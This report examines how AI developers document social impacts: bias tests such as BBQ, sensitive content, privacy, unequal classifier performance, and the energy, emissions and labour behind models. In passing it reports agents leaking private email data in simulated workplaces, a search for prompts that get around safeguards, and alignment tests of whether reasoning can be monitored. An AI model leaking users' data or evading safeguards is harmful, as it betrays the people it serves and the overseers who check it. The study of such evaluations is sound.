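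Fewer than 2% of all results in Every Eval Ever identify the service that ran the model, but the average is 27% when each of the 31 source formats counts equally. The overall figure is lower because a few large sources omit this information. One of them, the research paper site alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results.

The exact zero is another reason for doubt. Developers differ in almost everything else they publish, so it would be surprising if none had disclosed a temperature or an answer length for any of the 180 pairs. A gap in how the database collects developers' results seems a more likely explanation.

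The zero shows only that developers' settings are not reaching this database in a form that software can read. A real difference in the same direction is also plausible, since release reports that mention bias tend to give less detail about their methods than outside studies do, but the audit can't show how large that difference is. Checking the original documents for the 180 pairs for the two settings could settle the question, and would be a modest amount of work compared with building the database.

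Outside evaluators' records also leave out most settings, including only 16.6% of them on average.

### How little of the record concerns social impact

Most of this evidence is about what models can do. The 25 benchmarks with the most results in Every Eval Ever mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. None is mainly a test of stereotypes, toxicity, privacy or emissions, though two versions of RewardBench, which tests the models that score other models' answers, include a section on safety. These 25 account for only about a quarter of the results, so the other 2,200 or so benchmarks may include more social impact tests.

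Ghosh and colleagues sorted the 635 benchmarks in their audit into 18 categories. None is specifically for bias, unequal performance, privacy, environmental impact or labour, which makes evaluations of these impacts hard to find. The closest category is "safety", which covers toxicity and other harmful output but also includes several cybersecurity benchmarks that test hacking skills. A language model assigned the categories from the benchmarks' names alone, and the researchers then corrected some of them. For example, the model had put JudgeBench, which tests how well AI models grade answers, under law.

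As a result, the paper gives no figure for the share of results that concern social impact. It does report that developers are the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmark results and 15.1% of agent benchmark results. The low safety figure fits the earlier finding that outsiders study sensitive content heavily, although the cybersecurity tests make the comparison less exact.

Some capability results could still be useful for studying social impact. Global MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test with 912 results in the database, could show whether a model does worse in some languages than in others, but only if each language has a separate score. The description of the test's converter mentions only each model's reported score. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, lists what developers charge per token but not what a model cost to build.

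## What recent system cards say and leave out

The newest system cards are long, but little of their text covers social impact. In OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, the chapter on bias is less than a page long, while the chapter on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them is nearly 50 pages.

Reading system cards by hand can reveal things that software would probably miss, such as a test that a developer has stopped reporting. But it is slow and covers only a few prominent models, and an omission by one company isn't evidence about the rest of the industry.

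Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or around two hours of reading, and Anthropic's were the longest. Campsie and colleagues found the documents hard to compare because developers use them for different purposes. Some developers mainly report capability scores, while others give more space to safety tests or the decision to release the model.

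### Two OpenAI cards compared

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out eight weeks later and has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index. The table compares the two cards on the seven impact categories. It covers the nine chapters of the Astra card that come before the assessment of dangerous capabilities.

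| Impact category | GPT-5.6 (9 July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, chapters 1–9 (3 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | One test, in less than a page | No heading |
| Sensitive content | Scores for eight kinds of content, plus a forecast for real use | Scores for text, images and agents, plus tests for users under 18 |
| Unequal performance | No heading | No heading |
| Environmental cost | No heading, but computing time for one safety test | No heading |
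| Privacy | Filtering of personal information from training data | The same, plus tests for data leaks by agents |
| Financial cost | No heading | No heading |
| Data and moderation labour | A mention of "human trainers" | No heading |

Sensitive content gets by far the most attention. OpenAI built its main content tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so models fail them much more often than they fail in typical use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers to 98.2% of the prompts on hate but only 70.8% of those on gore, where GPT-5.5 had scored 80.0%. The two smaller models scored 60.0% and 58.5% on gore.

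OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce banned content in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the model write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. For banned sexual content, it forecast about 70 per 100,000, up from about 50 for GPT-5.5.

A forecast like this is more useful to a buyer than a score on unusually hard prompts, because it estimates what users will see. But it leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations that include images. OpenAI also used a loose statistical threshold, so about one comparison in ten could look like a real change by chance.

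Neither card has much on labour. In July, OpenAI listed "human trainers" among the people who provide or generate training data, but didn't say what they earn or who employs them. The September chapter on training refers only generally to "diverse datasets". OpenAI gives some details that are not in the system card in a separate summary of training content for the EU, where it reports that Astra's data included more than 1 million hours each of audio and video.

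The closest thing to an energy figure in either card is the computing time OpenAI spent searching for prompts that get around GPT-5.6's safeguards. The search took more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so this would come to at most about 280 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. The actual figure could be lower if OpenAI used newer chips, which do the same work with less electricity. Readers can't make a similar estimate for the model's training.

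Researchers have usually tested chatbot privacy by checking whether a model repeats personal details from its training data. Astra's card covers a newer problem, which is that an agent with access to someone's email can also send private information to the wrong person. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra leaked data in 4.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1%. With the default rules on asking users for permission, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while Astra's stayed about the same at 4.5%.

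### Other developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable has extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The summary lists bias, user wellbeing and integrity among the subjects tested. A bias score for this model would need a label showing which product it applies to, because safeguards can block some questions.

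The card for the next version covers some unusual subjects. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes sections on malicious influence campaigns and on model welfare, meaning the possible interests of the model itself. The launch page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Reuel and colleagues did not count prices like these as reporting on financial cost.

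Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated between February and early November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) both describe the purpose of a card as giving essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Bias could come under any of these, but energy and wages don't fit easily under any of them.

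Google DeepMind wrote that the Gemini 3 Pro card had more essential information than earlier cards, and hoped that details of the training data, distribution and intended uses would help people build on the model. On bias, Vladimirova and colleagues give the card as an example of a document that emphasises safety and review processes rather than evidence that a reader could audit and compare.

Meta and xAI now publish more than they used to. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report, but Free Systems lists cards for three of Meta's Muse models from August and September 2026. The earlier xAI models in Reuel and colleagues' count scored 0 in every category, but Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

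The index also includes two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Vladimirova and colleagues say the report on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, has little or no explicit discussion of bias. That report dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about what DeepSeek publishes now.

### Which topics have gained room

OpenAI's system cards now regularly cover mental health and child safety. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 had one line of scores for mental health and another for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing both with long simulated conversations in which a program plays a difficult user. A bad reply at any point can count against the model, even if the last one is fine. Long conversations are a better test of a problem that may develop only over many messages.

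The September card added a separate section on users under 18, with tests in six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also included a section on MentalHealthBench, a related test.

The sections on under-18s and mental health are still short. Alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer and users intend, takes up far more of the extra space. The alignment chapter of the GPT-5.6 card, which includes tests of whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, is about 17 pages long. OpenAI's Astra card covers these subjects in two chapters totaling about 51 pages. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research contributed some of the results.

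OpenAI's July system card had a bias chapter between the chapters on alignment and dangerous capabilities. The September card, for Astra, has a second alignment chapter there instead. OpenAI might report a bias result elsewhere in the Astra card or in another document.

Privacy coverage also shrank in OpenAI's main table of content tests. The December table included a score for personal data (96.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking), but the July table did not. Coverage of environmental impact and labour could not shrink much, because OpenAI's earlier release reports already had very little on either.

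The influence-campaign tests in Anthropic's card cover people using a model to mislead the public, so the tests could be relevant to elections. They don't show whether the model gives balanced answers to voters' questions, which requires a separate test of political even-handedness.

Testing these new subjects makes sense given how people use chatbots. A teenager with an eating disorder may be at more risk from a bad conversation with a chatbot than from a stereotype in a short story. But developers could add these tests without dropping older ones, especially in documents long enough to take two hours to read.

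### How the BBQ bias test works

BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a set of multiple-choice questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. It tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain the answer. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi with an app, and the model has to choose who was uncomfortable using the phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "unknown".

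Each question has a short and a long version. The short version doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". The long version adds a sentence that reveals the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it. A model that relies on the stereotype might choose the grandfather even when the text makes clear that the answer is the grandson.

The bias score starts with the balance between stereotyped answers and the opposite:

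- balance = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1
- bias score for long questions = balance
- bias score for short questions = balance × (1 − accuracy)

A score of 0 means the model leans neither way, 1 is the most stereotyped result, and −1 means every answer goes against the stereotype. Suppose a model answers 100 short questions. It correctly chooses "unknown" 90 times, the stereotyped person 8 times and the other person twice. The balance is 2 × (8 ÷ 10) − 1, or 0.6. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers, 0.1, gives a bias score of 0.06.

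Multiplying by the error rate makes sense, because a model that hardly ever guesses will rarely express a stereotype. But the score should be reported with the accuracy figure, because a model that always guesses, and splits its guesses evenly, gets a perfect bias score of 0 while getting every short question wrong.

The score also becomes less informative as models improve. A model that is right on 99% of short questions can't score above 0.01, even if all its errors are stereotyped. Campsie and colleagues describe the same problem with capability tests, where top models score so similarly that small differences mean little.

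### Following BBQ from card to card

BBQ is one of the few bias tests that several developers have used. Vladimirova and colleagues note that Mistral reported Mixtral's results on BBQ and BOLD, another bias test, and that the GPT-5 report also mentions a BBQ evaluation. A natural next step would be to check whether OpenAI's later models did better.

The GPT-5.6 card doesn't continue the series of BBQ results, because its only heading under bias is a different test, First-Person Fairness. OpenAI introduced this method in 2024 to check whether a chatbot answers the same request differently depending on the user's name, for example when the name suggests a man or a woman. This is closer to how people use ChatGPT than BBQ's multiple-choice questions are. But it measures how the model treats its user, not which stereotypes it applies to other people, so its results can't be compared with BBQ scores.

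Scores can be hard to compare over time even when a developer keeps the same test. In December, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Thinking a score of 93.0% for "violence". In July it renamed this category "gore", said the evaluation had not changed, and gave GPT-5.1 Thinking 80.0%. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards because model versions, datasets and scoring methods change over time. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the 13-point drop came from the model.

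### What a reader needs to compare two BBQ scores

Small scoring decisions, such as how to count refusals, can change a model's result considerably. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 short questions, gives 8 stereotyped answers and 2 opposite ones, and refuses the other 10. The table shows four ways to score these responses.

| How the evaluator treats refusals | Accuracy | Bias score |
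|---|---|---|
| As "unknown" | 90% | 0.06 |
| Left out | 89% | 0.07 |
| As errors, but not as guesses about a person | 80% | 0.12 |
| As errors, and as answers other than "unknown" | 80% | −0.04 |

The third method gives twice the score of the first, and the fourth makes the same model appear to lean against stereotypes. If a developer reported only the score, readers could not tell which method it had used.

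A reader would also need to know:

- whether the figure is for short questions, long questions or an average of both;
- whether the developer multiplied the balance by the error rate, since the balance of 0.6 in the earlier example becomes 0.06;
- which groups the questions covered, because a positive score for age and a negative one for religion can cancel out;
- what instructions the model received, and whether the product's safety filters were on.

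The last point matters because developers don't always test the same way, even within one card. OpenAI ran Astra's main content tests without the product's outer safeguards, but ran the tests for under-18s with the protections for that age group in place. Both choices are reasonable, since testing without the safeguards measures the model itself, and testing with the protections is closer to what a teenager would see.

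The Fairness Cards that Vladimirova and colleagues propose would cover most of these details. The cards' eight required parts also include which harms the test was designed to find, which groups and combinations of groups it covered, what score counts as a failure, and how the developer will monitor the model after release. A university testing one model could fill in a short version, while a company would also describe its filters and how they differ from the underlying model. The developer could keep its training data secret, because the card mainly describes the test.

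Their Qwen experiment produced 3,200 texts from 320 prompts. The highest rate of stereotyped words for any group was 4% in personnel memos, 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants, 13% in notes on workplace incidents and 23% in stories. The highest rate also varied from 9.4% to 12.5% when the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the random settings.

The experiment is better evidence about how much the model stereotypes overall than about whether it treats groups unequally. Results for the four groups were nearly the same across all the prompts combined. Changing the kind of prompt affected how often the model used stereotyped words, but the experiment gives less reason to think it would affect which group was stereotyped most. The experiment also tested only one small model and measured stereotyping with a list of keywords, which can miss subtler stereotypes.

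One objection to a standard card is that companies would fill it in to look responsible without fixing anything. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card would at least make disagreements visible, because it standardises what evaluators disclose without standardising what counts as fair. They also acknowledge that a company could choose flattering prompts. For example, a card would show that the company had tested only memos, but a reader would have to know that stories tend to produce worse results to see that the choice was flattering.

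Vladimirova and colleagues argue that general safety training usually improves average behaviour, which can hide a group for whom the model gets worse. This is their answer to the objection that such training will make models fairer anyway. They would see less need for a special card if large studies found similar results across prompts, scoring methods and refusal rules.

The paper includes two completed Fairness Cards, one for the Qwen experiment and one for an imaginary commercial system. A card for a real chatbot would be a better test because it would show how much of this information a company is willing to release.

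### Late, partial and missing cards

Developers publish some cards after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. According to the card, Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Under this policy, a company that adopts a preview version has to rely on the shorter card.

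Google DeepMind's index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". The label is a fair warning that the model is unfinished, but an experimental model can still produce stereotypes or leak private information. A short list of the tests Google had and hadn't run would have been more useful than no card.

Readers can't easily use the index to check for delays, because it gives only one date for each card, the date Google published or last updated it. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after the preview card came out.

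A card may also cover only some versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published on 5 March 2026, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no card of its own at launch. Many of the results may apply to both, but related models can behave quite differently. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, for example, scored 12 points apart on the gore test.

OpenAI documents some newer models in addenda to older system cards. Its *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists the document on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card. This avoids repetition, but readers have to combine two documents and work out which of the older results still apply.

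Updates can improve a system card. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to the Astra card, with entries on three days in the card's first month. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had set the tests up incorrectly. Anyone who copied the scores at launch would have the wrong ones, but could find the correction in the list.

### The child-safety classifier card

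OpenAI's fullest recent report on unequal performance covers an image classifier, not a chatbot. In November 2026 the company released a model that detects child sexual abuse images, with a card that reports results by estimated age, race and sex. Online platforms and investigators use such classifiers to find images that nobody has identified before. They can already find known images by matching them against a database.

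*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes the card as the first of its kind in child safety. It reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

A platform can use these results to set a lower threshold for flagging an image, or to send more borderline images to human reviewers. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures, and the card gives detailed figures on this trade-off. OpenAI and the organisations that supply training images can look for the cause of the gap, and researchers can check whether later versions reduce it.

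The figures have limits. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted images from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US, and these may differ from the images on a particular platform. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the article, led the original model card proposal, so the article's praise for the format isn't surprising. But a gap of at least 23 points is large enough to need an explanation.

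This card was easier to write than a similar one for a chatbot would be, because a detector is either right or wrong about each image, much like the smile detector in the 2018 proposal. A chatbot can fail in many more ways. Developers could still report some of a chatbot's results by group, such as its accuracy on the same questions in English, Arabic and Yoruba.

Rodriguez and colleagues think that fear of criticism and legal liability discourages companies from publishing such results. OpenAI has disclosed a serious weakness in its classifier, but competitors that publish nothing may have the same weakness or a worse one. Until they publish comparable figures, a platform can't tell whether switching to another classifier would protect Black children better.

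## What outsiders can measure of energy, emissions and labour

When a developer publishes no energy figure for a model, outsiders can sometimes estimate one from the chips the developer used and how long they ran. If outsiders can download the model, they can also measure how much electricity it uses to answer questions. Neither method shows how much the people who labelled the model's data earned, because the finished model contains no record of it.

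### How to estimate training energy

Estimates of training usually rest on two formulas:

- energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × data-centre overhead
- emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, so an overhead of 1.2 means cooling and other equipment add 20% to the computers' use. Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas that power stations emit per kilowatt-hour they supply.

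A developer running 1,000 chips at an average of 400 watts for 30 days, with an overhead factor of 1.2, would use about 346,000 kilowatt-hours. This would emit about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent on a low-carbon grid like France's, at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 148 tonnes on a grid at 429 grams.

| Input | Who knows it | What an outsider can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | The developer | The total computation, if known, and an assumed efficiency |
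| Average power per chip | The developer or its cloud provider | The manufacturer's maximum |
| Data-centre overhead | The data centre's operator | A typical figure, such as 1.1 or 1.2 |
| Carbon intensity | Anyone who knows where and when training took place | The average for the developer's country |

Outsiders rarely know both a model's training time and the number of chips used to train it. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, used Epoch AI's database of 897 notable AI systems, which had both figures for only 15% of them.

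For another 11%, Morand and colleagues estimated chip time by dividing the total number of calculations in the training run by the chip's speed, which they assumed to be about 27% of its maximum in practice. They got the 27% from models for which they could use both methods. They had no estimate for the remaining three quarters of the database.

In their worked example, GPT-4, they started from 57 million chip-hours, a figure itself estimated from Epoch AI's data. From this they estimated 32.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity and about 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a fifth of it from making the hardware. They assumed an overhead factor of 1.2 and, because OpenAI is a US company, the average US grid. If the same electricity came from a grid as clean as France's, emissions from running the hardware would fall from about 12,200 tonnes to 1,900.

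### What AI21's figures imply

AI21 Labs gave unusually full information about its Jurassic-2 models in 2024, though it dropped its energy and emissions figures a year later. The company's 2024 report, published by Stanford CRFM, lists energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and emissions of "2-300" tonnes. Dividing emissions by energy gives the carbon intensity that AI21 must have assumed.

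| Reading of "2-300" | Lowest carbon intensity | Highest carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 300 tonnes | 2.6 g/kWh (2 t ÷ 760,000 kWh) | 526 g/kWh (300 t ÷ 570,000 kWh) |
| 200 to 300 tonnes | 263 g/kWh (200 t ÷ 760,000 kWh) | 526 g/kWh (300 t ÷ 570,000 kWh) |

Taken literally, the range would fit anything from an almost carbon-free grid to a fairly dirty one, so readers would learn almost nothing from it. AI21 almost certainly meant 200 to 300 tonnes. The index's scorers seem to have read it that way, since they noted that the first digit could be 2 or 3, but Wan and colleagues still repeated the range as "2 – 300" tonnes in the following year's index.

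Pairing the low figures with low and the high with high narrows the result to between 351 and 395 grams. That is close to the US average of 385 grams that Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) uses. AI21 may simply have multiplied its energy use by a national average. If so, the emissions figure adds no information to the energy figure and doesn't reflect where the training took place. AI21 named Amazon and Google as its cloud providers but didn't give the locations of their data centres.

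The energy figure is harder to check. AI21 reported eight weeks of work on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPU v4 chips. If the A100s ran at their 400-watt maximum for all eight weeks, they would have used about 413,000 kilowatt-hours. That leaves 157,000 to 347,000 kilowatt-hours for the TPUs, or an average of 57 to 126 watts each, even if none of the energy went to cooling. This seems low for chips that train large models, so some of the hardware probably ran for less than the full eight weeks. AI21 didn't publish the hours for each type of chip, so outsiders can't confirm this.

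Morand and colleagues' shortcut gives an energy estimate close to AI21's. The company reported 6 × 10²³ calculations. An A100 can do 312 trillion a second at full speed, so at 27% of that speed the job would take about 2 million chip-hours. At 400 watts, that is roughly 790,000 kilowatt-hours, just above the top of AI21's range. This treats every chip as an A100 and ignores overhead, but it suggests the company's figure is about the right size.

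### BLOOM, a fully documented model

For an early open model called BLOOM, researchers had nearly all of the information that AI21 left out. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained it on a French public supercomputer. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, calculated its footprint as follows:

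1. Training took 1,082,990 chip-hours on A100s. At 400 watts, that makes 433,196 kilowatt-hours.
2. The local grid emitted about 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives 24.7 tonnes.
3. Servers also draw power when they are switched on but doing nothing. This added 14.6 tonnes.
4. Making the servers and chips added another 11.2 tonnes, spread over the hours BLOOM used them.

The total is 50.5 tonnes, about twice what the standard formula gives without overhead. A developer could honestly report either 25 or 50 tonnes for the same training run, depending on what it counted.

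Some uncertainty remains even here. Luccioni and colleagues measured the power of the whole system during training at 200 kilowatts. Over 118 days, that is about 568,000 kilowatt-hours and 32 tonnes of emissions, but steps 2 and 3 of their estimate add up to 39 tonnes. The difference may come from step 1, which assumes that every chip ran at its rated maximum.

Excluding idle power and manufacturing, BLOOM's final training run produced 24.7 tonnes of emissions, while BigScience's total was 66 tonnes once smaller trial models, testing and data processing were included. A figure for a single training run can therefore leave out more than half of the emissions from developing a model.

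BLOOM's emissions were low mainly because it was trained on low-carbon French electricity. It used more energy than OPT, a Meta model of similar size (433 megawatt-hours against 324), but emitted about a third as much. In the LLaMA paper, Meta's researchers removed this effect by applying the US average carbon intensity to every model. On that basis, BLOOM would have emitted more than OPT, roughly 180 tonnes against 140. This is a fair way to compare the models' efficiency, but it doesn't show what any of them emitted.

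### Measuring models in use

Outsiders can measure energy use better when they can run the model themselves. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on 16 chips for 18 days, during which it answered about 231,000 requests. The system used 914 kilowatt-hours, or about 4 watt-hours per request. Around three quarters of this energy went to keeping the model loaded in memory, whether or not anyone was using it. The chips drew only 78 to 171 watts each, so an estimate based on their 400-watt maximum would have been two to five times the measured power.

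The energy measured per prompt depends heavily on how busy the system is. A commercial service handles many requests at once and spreads the power over all of them, but some tests run one request at a time. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of tests on the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B. One implied about 1.7 watt-hours per prompt and the other about 0.28, and both can be correct because they measured different conditions.

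Independent measurements are most useful for comparing models that one team has tested in the same way. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni and colleagues list the chip energy used for 1,000 queries, which ranges from 0.06 watt-hours for a tiny language model to 3,426 watt-hours for Cohere's Command-R Plus. The tasks and model types differ, but a gap that large gives a buyer a strong reason to check whether a smaller model would meet their needs.

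Outsiders can't test the energy use of closed models directly. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* describes how well they can work out a model's energy use: "For training, not really. For inference, kind of." Estimates for inference, which means running a trained model, rely on open models as stand-ins for closed ones.

Outsiders now try to estimate the energy use of closed models too. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released a dashboard that ranks models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by energy intensity. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), the group estimated that the bigger models, including Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use on average almost four times as much energy as the companies' smaller ones, Haiku and Terra.

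These estimates are relative, and no developer had published a comparison of its own models that could be used to check them. The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap News he hoped companies who disagreed would "prove it with some actual data".

### How much AI use has no environmental disclosure

Luccioni and colleagues also tried to measure how much AI use involves models with any published environmental information. They took the 20 most used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, and sorted them by what each developer had published.

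| Disclosure | Models | Share of use, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Energy or emissions figures | 1 | 2% |
| Enough information for an outside estimate | 3 | 14% |
| Neither | 16 | 84% |

The only model with direct figures was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The criterion for the middle group is lenient, because a developer could meet it just by releasing the model's weights, without any information on training. The shares cover one platform in one month and leave out people who use a chatbot through its own app or website. The share without disclosure could well be higher among ordinary ChatGPT users, since OpenAI had published no environmental figures for its models by then.

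When developers publish nothing, weak estimates can spread widely. One common claim is that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 interview in which Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, who had no connection to OpenAI, guessed that a chatbot exchange cost ten times as much as a search. Someone then multiplied this by Google's 2009 estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per search.

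Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, and 53 repeated the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with a search. That figure was probably far too high by then. Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical request in 2025, and in June that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34. Altman didn't explain what his figure included, so readers can't tell whether it is comparable with Epoch AI's estimate.

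### What Google and Mistral published in 2025

Google and Mistral each published a more detailed account that summer. Google's researchers measured energy use at the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini and divided it by the number of prompts. They reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in May 2025. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of that, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, and idle backup machines and data-centre overhead about 0.02 each.

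Google would have reported 0.10 watt-hours if it had counted only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres. It deserves credit for publishing the larger figure and explaining the difference. The larger figure excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French environment agency, on a life-cycle analysis of its Large 2 model, and two other consultancies reviewed the work. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports total emissions of 20,400 tonnes and water use of 281,000 cubic metres for the model. It also gives figures for one 400-token response, around a page of text.

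| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured | Median Gemini text prompt | 400-token response from Le Chat |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| How it counted electricity emissions | After clean-energy purchases | Local grid average |
| Water | 0.26 mL, for cooling on site | 45 mL, including upstream use |
| Making the hardware | Included in emissions | Included |
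| Training | Left out | Included in the model's total |

Mistral's emissions per response are nearly 40 times Google's, but much of this gap comes from how Google accounted for its emissions. Google used the market-based approach, which Meta also used to report zero emissions for Llama 4. This gave Google an emissions rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, whereas the average for the grids it used was 345. With the grid average, Google's emissions come to about 0.09 grams per prompt, and Mistral's are about 12 times as high. Differences in answer length, model size and data-centre efficiency could explain the rest of the gap, but neither company published enough to separate their effects.

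Mistral described its total for Large 2 both as the footprint of training and as the impact after 18 months of use, so readers can't tell how much came from each. The total runs only to January 2025, about six months after the model's release in July 2024, so the 18 months may include development.

About 18 billion responses, at 1.14 grams each, would account for the whole 20,400 tonnes. Training probably made up a large part of the total, but calculating its share requires the number of responses, which Mistral did not report. Mistral called the ratio of use to total impact "key", but proposed that companies be free to keep it internal. It also described the study as a first approximation because it had no reliable data on the impact of making AI chips.

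### What critics of the Google study said

Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* grades these disclosures and gives Google a B-. It praises Google's method as novel and well described, but criticises the company for not explaining what a median query looks like, giving no totals, using market-based emissions and counting only on-site water. It also criticises Mistral's report for leaving out total energy.

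The complaint about the median matters because Google's method can give a figure far below the average for all prompts. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models rather than individual prompts, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and answers 60% of prompts, while a large one uses 2 watt-hours and answers the rest. Google's method would give 0.2 watt-hours, although the average across all prompts would be 0.92.

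Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort an average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give Gemini's total energy use, which includes the demanding prompts.

The method also makes it harder to interpret Google's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models. Some of the fall could have come from sending the median prompt to a smaller model, which would save energy without making any model more efficient.

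Google's water figure drew a sharper dispute. Shaolei Ren, a University of California professor who studies AI's water use, objected to Google's statement that 0.26 millilitres was far below earlier estimates of up to 50. Ren's research had also counted the water used by power stations, and he said Google had compared its on-site figure with the highest total in his study, according to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, told reporters that Google's figure was only "the tip of the iceberg", as Windows Central reports.

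ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* reports that Google rejected the criticism. Masley also defended the company in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*. He objected to the suggestion that Google was hiding information and complained that the news article carrying the criticism lacked an actual number.

Ren is right that the comparison was unfair, but 50 millilitres can't be the right figure for Google's prompt. If 0.24 watt-hours of electricity needed that much water, each kilowatt-hour would need more than 200 litres. Google's cooling uses 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. Ren's estimate was for GPT-3, an older model that probably needed far more electricity per answer. Adding the water that power stations use would raise Google's figure, perhaps several times over, but by far less than 200 times.

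### Newer figures cover whole companies

Most of the environmental information that appeared in 2026 is about companies rather than models. In Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), de Vries-Gao ranks Meta first for environmental transparency, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second, and Amazon last. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, told Axios she would like a single standard for environmental reporting.

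Company reports are a poor source on AI because they combine it with everything else a data centre does, such as streaming films. Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that there was "no line item for AI in most or any" of the tech industry's reports. The emissions reports that California required from large companies in November 2026 also cover the whole company. They should still be more informative for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI and had never published a carbon report.

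Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) used Anthropic's deals for computing power to project that the company could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. The forecast covers data centres that may open late or run below capacity. Even if it proves accurate, nobody outside Anthropic could divide the total among Claude models, or between training and use.

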